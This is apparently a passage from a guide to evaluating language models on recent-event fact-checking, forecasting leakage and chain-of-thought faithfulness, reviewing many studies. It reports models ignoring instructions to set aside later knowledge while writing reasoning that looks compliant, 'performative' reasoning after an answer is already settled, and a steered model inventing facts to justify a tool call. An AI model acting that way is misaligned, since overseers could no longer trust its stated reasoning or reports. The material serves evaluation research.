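| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |

The change from Baseline to Passage-first estimates the effect of the priority rule, and the change from Passage-first to Verify estimates the effect of adding the check. For o4-mini, the rule raised gullibility by 15.1 points and the check lowered it by only 1.8. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rule raised it by 6.0 points and the check lowered it by 17.5. Gullibility rose with the rule and fell with the check in all five models, so whether a model's Verify score was above or below its Baseline score depended on which effect was larger.

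These estimates are rough because the prompts differ in other wording. Passage-first tells the model to use its own knowledge if the passage is insufficient, while Verify tells it to abstain. Some of the apparent benefit of checking may come from the instruction to abstain.

Even a well-worded request to check a passage doesn't give the model any information to check it against. Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On older events, this prompt restored 82.5 to 98.9 percent of the correct answers that models had given under Baseline but abandoned for false ones under Verify. On the newest events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2 percent of the false answers. It usually had no knowledge to compare them with, and FutureBench gave it no search tool.

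An evaluator testing a product that can search should give it passages about new events, half of them true and half false, ask it to verify each one, and look in the trace for a second source. If the model says it verified a false report that Ruiz won in Eastmere, the trace should contain text about the result from a source other than the report or a copy of it. If the trace shows no attempt to find a second source, the model can at most have checked that the passage was coherent, which doesn't establish that it was true.

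### Real news that looks invented

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) studies forecasting systems that read news articles and tests whether their models can spot a fake one. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether single passages were fabricated, given the date of the forecast. They flagged 92 to 100 percent of the fabricated passages, but also 20 to 68 percent of the genuine ones (46 percent overall).

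A test with only fabricated passages would have made these models look almost perfect. They flagged fabricated passages more often than genuine ones, and their balanced accuracy works out at around 75 percent, so the paper's conclusion that they can't tell invented news from real news is slightly too strong. Their performance is still poor in practice, because if one passage in five were fabricated, about two-thirds of the flagged passages would be genuine.

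Models can also reject true claims after reading accurate evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models weigh their priors against evidence. They first asked each model for its verdict on a claim several times without evidence. If the verdict never changed, they treated the model as confident, and otherwise as uncertain. Then they supplied evidence and calculated two rates:

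- The correction rate is the share of initially wrong verdicts that the model changes to the right one after reading accurate evidence.
- The persistence rate is the share of initially right verdicts that the model keeps after reading misleading evidence.

On claims from existing fact-checking collections, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67 percent of the wrong verdicts it had been uncertain about, but only 41 percent of those it had been confident in. It kept 72 percent of the right verdicts it had been confident in and 44 percent of those it had been uncertain about. A strong prior therefore protects a model from bad evidence but also makes it harder to correct.

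For newer events, Sun and colleagues used 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current-events pages in 2024 and 2025, keeping only claims the models had judged wrongly without evidence. They then gave the models the sources Wikipedia cites. Phi-4 still gave the wrong verdict 75 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 74 percent, DeepSeek-V3 43 percent and Llama3-8B less than 3 percent.

Llama3-8B scored highest of the group on the new claims, but all of those claims were true, so a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. On the older claims, when the evidence was misleading, Llama3-8B kept only about 30 percent of the correct verdicts it had been confident in. It may have done well on the new claims more because it accepts the evidence it is given than because it reads carefully. Testing it on false claims about the same events would have shown which explanation was right.

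### Scores before and after the cutoff

Two studies compared older models' verdicts on older and newer claims, and got opposite results. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models without search. One of its measures is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. A model that always answers "false" scores 0, however many of the claims are false.

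All seven models scored lower on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.405 to −0.022, and the share of claims it marked "unknown" rose from 7.5 to 29.0 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell only from 0.471 to 0.291. However, the date ranges were the same for every model, even though their training cutoffs differed. Claude's knowledge ran to late 2024 and GPT-4o's to October 2023, so Claude had more recent background knowledge for judging the 2025 claims.

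Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o web search and, to save money, reran only the claims it had got wrong. It corrected 53 percent of them, but the test couldn't measure how many right verdicts would have changed to wrong ones after a search.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) used 61,514 claims in 30 languages and found that most models were more accurate on claims from after their cutoffs. Without search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.57 to 80.45 percent and GPT-3.5's from 66.05 to 79.75 percent. These figures cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 percent of all claims, so it correctly settled only about 42 percent of the total.

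Saju and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rise. OpenAI may have updated its models after the stated cutoffs, some new claims concern old events, and the models may judge claims by their wording and plausibility. The mix of claims could also have changed. Claims up to 2020 came from one collection and later ones from another, so the pre-cutoff group included both collections and the post-cutoff group only the second. If a larger share of the post-cutoff claims were false, a model that tended to answer "false" would score higher on them without knowing or checking anything more. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims in each period would reveal this.

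### When a search finds nothing

A model can run a real search, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the claim is false. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its system uses GPT-4o in two roles, one to examine a video's content and one to search the web. The video in this case reported a real construction accident in which a steel bar had impaled someone. The content checker called this "highly improbable." The web checker found no reports and concluded that the story was made up.

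The system may have found nothing for other reasons. The accident may have had little coverage in English, local news sites may have used different words for it, and the system's date limits may have excluded the relevant pages. The system could have tried other queries but stopped.

The same reasoning led the system to the right verdict on a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the Moon. The search found only discussions of possible future impacts, so the system called the video fake. An evaluator who tested only false claims would have seen nothing wrong with this method. The inference is also much stronger for the Moon video, because a large impact would have been news worldwide, while a building-site accident might appear in one local paper.

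Finding nothing can count against a claim if the source is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) instructs models that a missing fact justifies a "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If Eastmere's official list of candidates omits someone, that person wasn't on the ballot. Their absence from the first ten search results, or from a complete list for the previous election, wouldn't settle the question.

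Graders need the same rule. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model check encyclopedia-style claims, tells the grader to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, and as insufficient if the evidence doesn't mention it. According to the paper, a grader without this rule would treat a lack of evidence as contradiction and overcount false claims.

Evaluators can test for the error directly by withholding the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave models 300 claims with evidence written for other claims, so the right response was that the evidence was insufficient. A 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43 claims, calling 32 refuted and 11 supported. A 27-billion-parameter model reached a verdict on 21, calling 14 refuted and seven supported. The smaller model's verdicts matched the correct labels on 27 claims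 and the larger model's on 17, and a test that scored only verdicts would have counted these as successful checks.

Unrelated evidence is a fairly easy test, because a model can notice that the topic doesn't match the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that what a test can show depends on how researchers construct the insufficient evidence. A harder case for the Eastmere claim would be an article that covers the campaign only up to the day before the vote.

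*LiveFact*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), includes cases like this. It has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, divided about equally into real, fake and ambiguous. Models judged each claim at three stages, using the titles, sources and dates of web pages from up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. Human reviewers decided which claims the evidence could settle at each stage. Three days before the event, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims.

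At that stage, Qwen3-32B was right 82.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 80.7 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B was right only 23.7 percent of the time because it kept giving firm verdicts. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have been right 84.2 percent of the time, more often than any of the 18 models. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each type of verdict equal weight. On that measure, the program would have scored about 30 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 33.5 percent for Llama.

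Fact-checking systems have trouble with uncertainty too. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition, a contest for automated fact-checkers, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Training may be partly responsible. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that developers usually train such systems on claims paired with complete evidence, so the systems never learn to withhold a verdict when evidence is missing. The paper's method trains a model on each claim both with and without its evidence, and penalizes it for keeping its verdict when the evidence is removed.

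### What date the model assumes

A model may reject a true claim because it is wrong about today's date. If it assumes the year is 2024, a report from November 2026 will look like a prediction or a hoax. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when Karpathy tested it, treating articles from 2025 as forgeries.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) looks for this assumption in verb tenses, using sentences such as "The party was fun in 2025" and "The party is fun in 2025" to test which tense models are more likely to use for each year. When other prompts named events from 2010 to 2028 without giving the year, the models mostly used the past tense, even for future events. This tendency was stronger in models with additional training on example responses. A model may therefore describe an election in the past tense without having any information that it took place.

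The assumed date can also affect a search. For the Moon video, GPT-4o's first query was "Moon struck by asteroid October 2023." The video's caption gave no date, but October 2023 is GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have treated that month as the present. In another case, the same system labeled a real video fake partly because it treated February 29, 2024, as a nonexistent date.

To find out whether a model rejects claims because it lacks the current date, an evaluator can run the same true and false claims with and without the date in the prompt. If the model accepts many more true claims when it has the date, and no more false ones, its earlier rejections were probably due to not having it. If it accepts more of both, the date has only made it more likely to accept any claim. The evaluator should also note whether the product adds the date automatically, since the same model may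 have it in an app but not in a developer's test. The models in *One Fabrication Is Enough* had the date and still called almost half of the genuine news fabricated, so supplying it won't prevent every false rejection.

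## Testing whether a model can set aside what it knows

When a model forecasts as of an earlier date, its stated procedure is to use only information from before that date. A trace can't confirm that it did so, because a model can use what it learned in training without making a tool call.

Researchers would like models to be able to set aside what they know, because forecasts about the real future take months or years to grade, while thousands of past questions already have answers. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model to disregard what it knows makes those past questions usable. They call this "simulated ignorance" and use "true ignorance" for cases where the event came after the model's cutoff. They argue that if the instruction works, a model should forecast about equally well in both cases.

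### Simulated and real ignorance

The test used nine models and yes/no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The older questions resolved, meaning that their outcomes became official, before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among the models. The newer ones resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The total is 477 questions in the paper's summary but 470 in its description of the data. The paper lists 201 older and 276 newer questions, 477 in total, for four of the models and slightly fewer for the other five.

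Li and colleagues tested each model with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. In each case, the model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. They ran each of the four conditions three times and averaged the probabilities.

Without the date instruction, the models had much better (lower) Brier scores on the older questions than on the newer ones. A perfect instruction would have closed this gap by raising their error on the older questions. The actual instruction closed 48 percent of the gap. The table shows the remaining gaps in Brier score.

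| Models | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained to reason at length | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six others | 0.064 | 0.067 |

The average gap for direct answers is about 0.07, which implies a gap of about 0.14 before the instruction. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap only without the date instruction and widened it slightly with the instruction, although the paper concludes that such reasoning narrows the gap.

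The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes an election result harder to suppress than a company's quarterly figures. The gap on business questions may also have been small to begin with, since a model is less likely to have learned their answers.

### How much of the gap could be legitimate

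Li and colleagues' expectation that a model following the instruction will show no gap is too strict. Suppose a model had no information from after January 1, 2023. Its information would be at most 15 months old for the older questions and at least two years old for the newer ones. The recency effect alone would probably make its forecasts better on the older questions.

The paper's check on difficulty doesn't settle this. In each question's first two weeks, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were barely harder for people. But they could read that day's news in both periods, so their background knowledge stayed current.

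Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative. The questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but largely before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in others. DeepSeek scored better, with 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did worse, with 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it isn't the better forecaster in general.

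Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't easily explain the difference of 0.068, but the recency effect still could. Li and colleagues argue that both models were equally far from the outcomes, but they matched the questions by calendar date, not by distance from each model's cutoff. DeepSeek's training data covered the weeks before each outcome, including late polls and the state of negotiations, while GPT-5.1's ended one to three months earlier. DeepSeek could have used that background without remembering any of the results.

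The recency effect may account for only part of the difference. When Zhang and Stadie limited their clean forecasts to a window common to all five models, the gaps between earlier and later questions collapsed. Their models and questions differed from those in the two-model comparison, so this is only a rough guide. The paper reporting that comparison also gives no number of questions or margin of error for it.

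It matters less for the claim under test whether DeepSeek remembered outcomes or only late background, because the instruction ruled out everything after January 1, 2023. A model that relied on a poll from November 2024 would also have broken it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek didn't follow the instruction, and weaker evidence that it remembered the outcomes.

Li and colleagues also plotted scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek's jumped by about 0.17 at its later cutoff. These jumps suggest remembered outcomes more than the recency effect, but quarterly averages can make a steep slope look like a jump, and the paper plots only two of the nine models.

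Some of the questions the paper treats as new may not have been new to the models it tested. One of the paper's examples of true ignorance is Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. But the model's stated cutoff is January 2025, and its reasoning cited a report of November 25, 2024, that a deal was close. Misclassifying such questions would make the measured gap too small.

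An evaluator can remove most of the recency problem by keeping the same length of time between the instructed date and the outcomes. The dates below would suit a model whose training data ends in June 2026.

| Questions | Date in the instruction | Outcomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Old | June 30, 2025 | September to November 2025 |
| New | June 30, 2026 | September to November 2026 |

A model that followed the instruction would forecast both sets with background knowledge two to five months old. If it does much better on the old set and human forecasters don't, it probably used the knowledge it says it ignored. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, because people kept writing about early 2025 for another year, so the model probably knows that period better than early 2026.

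Two models that differ only in their cutoffs would make a cleaner comparison than GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a family of models with the same design, size and training method, each trained on text up to a different date. The forecasts of a model whose training ended on the date in the instruction show what a later model should forecast if it obeys. Companies rarely offer such a family, so this works mainly for research models.

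### Reasoning that looks clean

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the step-by-step reasoning for references to anything after the instructed date. It found none in 98.8 percent of the reasoning from the three models trained to reason at length and 98.2 percent of the reasoning from the other six. Someone reading the reasoning would have found almost nothing wrong, yet the gaps remained, and the gap was larger for the three models trained to reason at length, even though their reasoning passed the check slightly more often.

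That difference of 0.6 points is too small to mean much. Human annotators and GPT-4o disagreed on about 6 percent of a sample of 36, so errors in checking could easily produce a gap that small. Li and colleagues suggest that training taught the reasoning models to write compliant explanations for answers they already knew. This is plausible, but the two groups also differ in developer, age and general ability, and a more capable model may remember more outcomes.

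Gemini 2.5 Flash openly broke the instruction when it predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify. Other examples can be hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4 percent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing the rarity of such ceasefires, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing.

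An instruction can change what a model claims to know without changing its answers. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict past economic figures, such as US inflation in June 2023, and to choose between "I already know the outcome" and "I do not know the outcome." In one version, they told it to assume the date was the last day of the month before. It then claimed to know the outcome in 1 percent of cases, down from 39 percent, while its accuracy stayed almost the same. An evaluator who kept only the answers the model called predictions would have kept nearly all the remembered ones too.

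Naming a date may even prompt a model to use what it learned about later events. Jia gave models monthly economic data and asked for market predictions, with and without the date. With the date, all six of the 2026 models tested made relatively more pessimistic predictions for crisis months such as September 2008. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism followed the false date. The effect didn't appear in the three openly available 2024 models where Jia could measure it. Telling a recent model to imagine that it is September 2008 could therefore prompt it to use the knowledge the user wants it to ignore.

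### Acting ignorant

Some tests grade whether a model answers as someone without the knowledge would. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to answer as if they had an earlier training cutoff and counted how often their answers changed to fit it. The answers did so for about 82.5 percent of direct questions, such as who the US president was, and 70.0 percent of questions about words that had changed meaning.

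The rate fell to 19.2 percent when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. In one question, a model pretending its cutoff was 2018 had to say when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer was 2020, but the pandemic, which the question didn't mention, had moved the games to 2021. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, passed about 70 percent of these questions, compared with 12.5 to 15.2 percent for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

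This result and the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found in reasoning models come from different tasks, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. A model that knows about the pandemic can work out that someone in 2018 would have said 2020, so good reasoning helps it pass by imitating ignorance. To forecast honestly, it would also have to keep what it knows from affecting the probability it gives, and no single answer would prove that it had done so.

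More reasoning doesn't always help with the imitation either. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of questions, keeping the direct and indirect ones that every model could answer without a pretended cutoff. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on the indirect questions from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. The best prompt, which had it first restate the pretended cutoff in one short sentence, raised its success to 64.6 percent. They suggest that long reasoning brings up later events, while the restatement keeps the model focused on the cutoff.

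Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured the opposite outcome, how often a model reveals knowledge from after a specified date. For stock prices and the dates of unexpected events, they first asked questions without a time limit and kept only those whose answers the model could recall. They then asked the same questions as of an earlier date. A stock forecast counted as leaked if it came within 3 percent of the real price a year later, and an event date counted if it was exactly right. They also asked models to list facts or research papers from before a given date, and counted any later item as a leak.

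The table shows the leakage rates without and then with an explicit instruction to avoid later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Event dates, as of a week before | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Event dates, as of a year before | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
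| Facts from Wikipedia | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

Instructing models to set aside what they knew worked well on stock prices and hardly at all on research papers. But a low rate of remembered answers doesn't show that a model forecast honestly. GPT-4o's stock forecasts differed from those of human analysts by an average of $72 without the instruction and $491 with it, so it may have avoided the remembered price by giving an absurd one.

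Some of the remaining "leaks" may also be lucky guesses. If prices a year ahead typically differ from a good forecast by around 40 percent, about 6 percent of such forecasts would fall within 3 percent of the real price. GPT-4o's rate of 7.2 percent would then be close to chance. ExAnte doesn't run the same task on prices from after the cutoff, which would measure that chance rate directly.

The memory check is also limited because a model may still know a fact that it fails to recall when asked one question, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out. Such a fact may have affected the forecasts that ExAnte excluded.

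### Scoring each claim in an explanation

A leaked fact may be decisive or may make no difference. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, weight each leak by its effect on the forecast. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits the written explanation into single claims.
2. A program looks up when each claim first became public and marks it as leaked if that was after the forecast date.
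3. The forecasting model runs again with different subsets of the claims, to estimate how much each one contributes to its score.
4. The leaked claims' contributions, divided by the contributions of all the claims, give the leakage rate.

The third step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that claim is added, taken over every possible order of adding the claims.

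For example, suppose a model forecasts the Eastmere election as of November 1. Its explanation makes two claims: that a rival candidate had withdrawn, and that Lindqvist led on election night. The withdrawal was public by then, but the lead is leaked. With only the withdrawal, the forecast's score improves by 0.2 over a baseline. With only the lead it improves by 0.5, and with both by 0.6. The withdrawal therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for a value of 0.15. The lead adds 0.5 or 0.4, for a value of 0.45. The leakage rate is 0.45/0.60, or 75 percent, although only half of the claims leaked. (If some claims lower the score, the method ignores the minus signs.)

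An explanation with 15 claims has 32,768 subsets, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample. They tested three models on 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs and 827 from after them. The newer questions are a control, since no model could have been trained on their outcomes.

| Method | Questions | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | Old | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
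| Date instruction only | New | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| With date-filtered search | Old | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| With date-filtered search | New | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The rates on new questions were close to zero with only an instruction, so the method seldom raises false alarms. The higher rates on old questions are good evidence that some explanations were based on remembered events.

However, the low figures don't prove that a model set aside what it knew, because the method checks only what the explanation states. The models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* kept their advantage while almost never mentioning later events. The weights may also be too low, because removing a leaked claim from the text doesn't remove it from the model's memory. A model that knows the outcome may give much the same forecast without the claim.

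*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose developers scan its reasoning for mentions of later events. They don't depend on the scan, because they use only models whose training cutoffs come before the test questions.

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-35B rank stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. Nobody forecasting on December 1, 2019, could have foreseen the pandemic. When given a date instruction, the model scored 0.704, where 0.5 means no skill. After it checked its own draft for information from after that date, its score fell to 0.602 and its leakage rate fell from 26.0 to 10.3 percent. On US Supreme Court cases, the same review lowered the score only from 0.815 to 0.813. Older rulings help to predict a court's decision, so there was less to gain from knowing the outcome.

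### Search results from after the date

The rates of 16.7 to 18.5 percent on new questions must come almost entirely from search, since the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The search tool was supposed to return only pages from before the forecast date.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often search engines' date filters fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100. A language model graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (directly gives the answer).

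| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contains major later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Directly gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

They found four common causes. Some sites update a page but keep its original date, as with a table of North Korean missile launches first published in 2017 and extended through 2023. An old article can carry links to new headlines. The date on a page can be wrong. A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

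To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its cutoff. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks or the answer itself. A researcher who trusted the date filter would have mistaken the effect of the leaks for forecasting skill.

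The effect in an ordinary test would probably be smaller. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received about five leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones that appeared with them in the search results. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way twice.

A model in this situation can follow its instructions and still see the answer. It may have used only pages dated before November 1, but if it says it used only information from before that date, it is wrong. As with other misleading tools, evaluators shouldn't count that statement as a false report unless the page made it obvious that the information was new. They should read the text the model received, since the dates in the trace may be wrong.

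A frozen archive is safer than a filter on the live web. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of public Reddit posts and comments, saved month by month as people wrote them. The database checks the time of every post before returning it, so the date limit doesn't depend on the model's behavior. Searching this archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, and Qwen3-32B's went from 0.234 to 0.179. These gains may be larger than usual, because the researchers chose questions partly by how strongly the earlier posts supported the eventual outcome.

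Limiting a model's searches to an archive keeps it from looking up the outcome, but it may still know the outcome from training. *OracleProto* (2026) therefore requires that both the model's own knowledge and everything it can retrieve end by the chosen date when a past forecast is replayed. It tests 27 model setups on 300 questions that are new to all of them, and blocks pages from the day each question resolved onward. The answer to one question, about a race in Monaco, was still available because a report of the race appeared the day before the recorded resolution date. An evaluator should therefore set the limit before the first public report of the outcome, which can be earlier than the recorded resolution date.

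## Testing whether stated reasoning produced the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers cannot check this apparent record of how the model reached its conclusion against a tool log. Reading it closely is not enough either, since a forecast can draw on later events that the reasoning never mentions. Researchers therefore interrupt the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or look for signs of the answer inside the model before it appears in the text.

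### Cutting the reasoning short

To test a finished response, an evaluator keeps only the first part of the reasoning, say a quarter, and makes the same model answer immediately. Repeating this with longer and shorter portions shows when the answer settles. The evaluator should compare each early answer with the model's final answer, even if the final answer is wrong, because the test is meant to find when the model reached its conclusion.

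If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it probably didn't need the reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, describe a case where the reasoning clearly helped. They used computer-generated logic puzzles in which nothing on the surface favors any answer. Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8 percent of the time when it answered immediately, which is about chance, and 51.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. On a public set of logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B was already right 58.0 percent of the time without reasoning, and 85.0 percent with it.

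Such a gain shows that writing out the reasoning helped, but not that every step contributed as described. Being interrupted is also unusual for a model, so a forced answer may be poor partly because of the interruption.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Using a probe requires access to those numbers, so outside researchers can probe only models they can download.

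*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, forced answering, and a monitor. The monitor was a second model that read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, it pointed to. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has apparently settled on an answer but is still writing as though undecided. The researchers call such reasoning "performative."

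They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to take several steps. On MMLU, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

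Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by calculating how quickly each method's accuracy rose during a response and taking the difference. For example, if the probe's accuracy rose from 90 to 100 percent and the monitor's from 50 to 100, the gap would be roughly 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
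| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, which seems to have reached its answer early on some of the harder questions too. The measure also misses any constant lead the probe has over the monitor. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, both would improve at the same rate, and the gap between their rates would be zero. Evaluators should therefore also report how accurate the probe is at the start.

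Recall probably explains much of the probe's early accuracy on MMLU. The probe was less accurate at the start in smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which presumably know fewer of the answers, and it began near chance in the smallest.

The probe's early readings can change. When R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe was at first about 90 percent confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. After R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, both its text and the probe's reading switched to another answer. Across R1's MMLU responses, such reconsiderations and sudden realizations were less than half as frequent when the probe had been at least 90 percent confident throughout. They seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading.

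### What a new event rules out

A model can't recall the outcome of an event that happened after its training cutoff, which rules out one way it could reach an answer before writing out its reasoning. It can still guess from its prior, or work out the answer without writing down the steps.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a guess of this kind. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, presumably because short trips are usually better on foot. Longer reasoning barely helped. One response mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash but did not settle whether it was.

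Jo also used a second model trained to answer questions about activations. Given activations from shortly before Qwen3-8B's recommendation, it answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so the reasoning may occasionally have overturned an early leaning. This evidence comes from a few responses to one question, and the readings depended heavily on how the questions to the second model were worded. In a check on passages that included the recommendation to walk, the second model identified it in 11 of 16 cases when given a choice between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open question.

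Jo's first run also shows how a length limit can distort such a test. Many responses hit the limit before reaching an answer, so reasoning appeared to reduce the error rate. When Jo raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), the apparent benefit disappeared.

The same thing could happen with the Eastmere election. A model that doesn't know the result could choose Ruiz immediately and then write a balanced discussion of both candidates. The election's date rules out memory of the result, but it doesn't show that the discussion led to the answer.

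### What a probe may be reading

Models also give reasons for their actions, such as "I searched because the question is about recent news." Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, examined whether two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had chosen to use a tool before they wrote any reasoning. They trained simple probes on the models' activations from just before the first word and tested the probes on two collections of requests.

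They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

The researchers then tried to change the decision. They took the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other responses, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. At the greatest strength, with reasoning on, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A vector taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

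The reasoning often justified the new decision. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Normally the model said it couldn't. With the added push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one test, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases where Qwen3-4B switched to making a tool call. In 53 of those cases, the judges found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

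This is good evidence that a model can write reasons to fit a decision that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that the decision was complete before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote. A request can also make the right choice obvious. If none of the available tools fits the request, a probe may detect only that mismatch and still correctly predict that the model won't call a tool.

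Another objection, from Han and colleagues, is that a probe meant to detect a model's final answer may instead detect the next candidate the model will mention, because just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer. Both used activations from the same points in the text, just before the model first named a wrong candidate.

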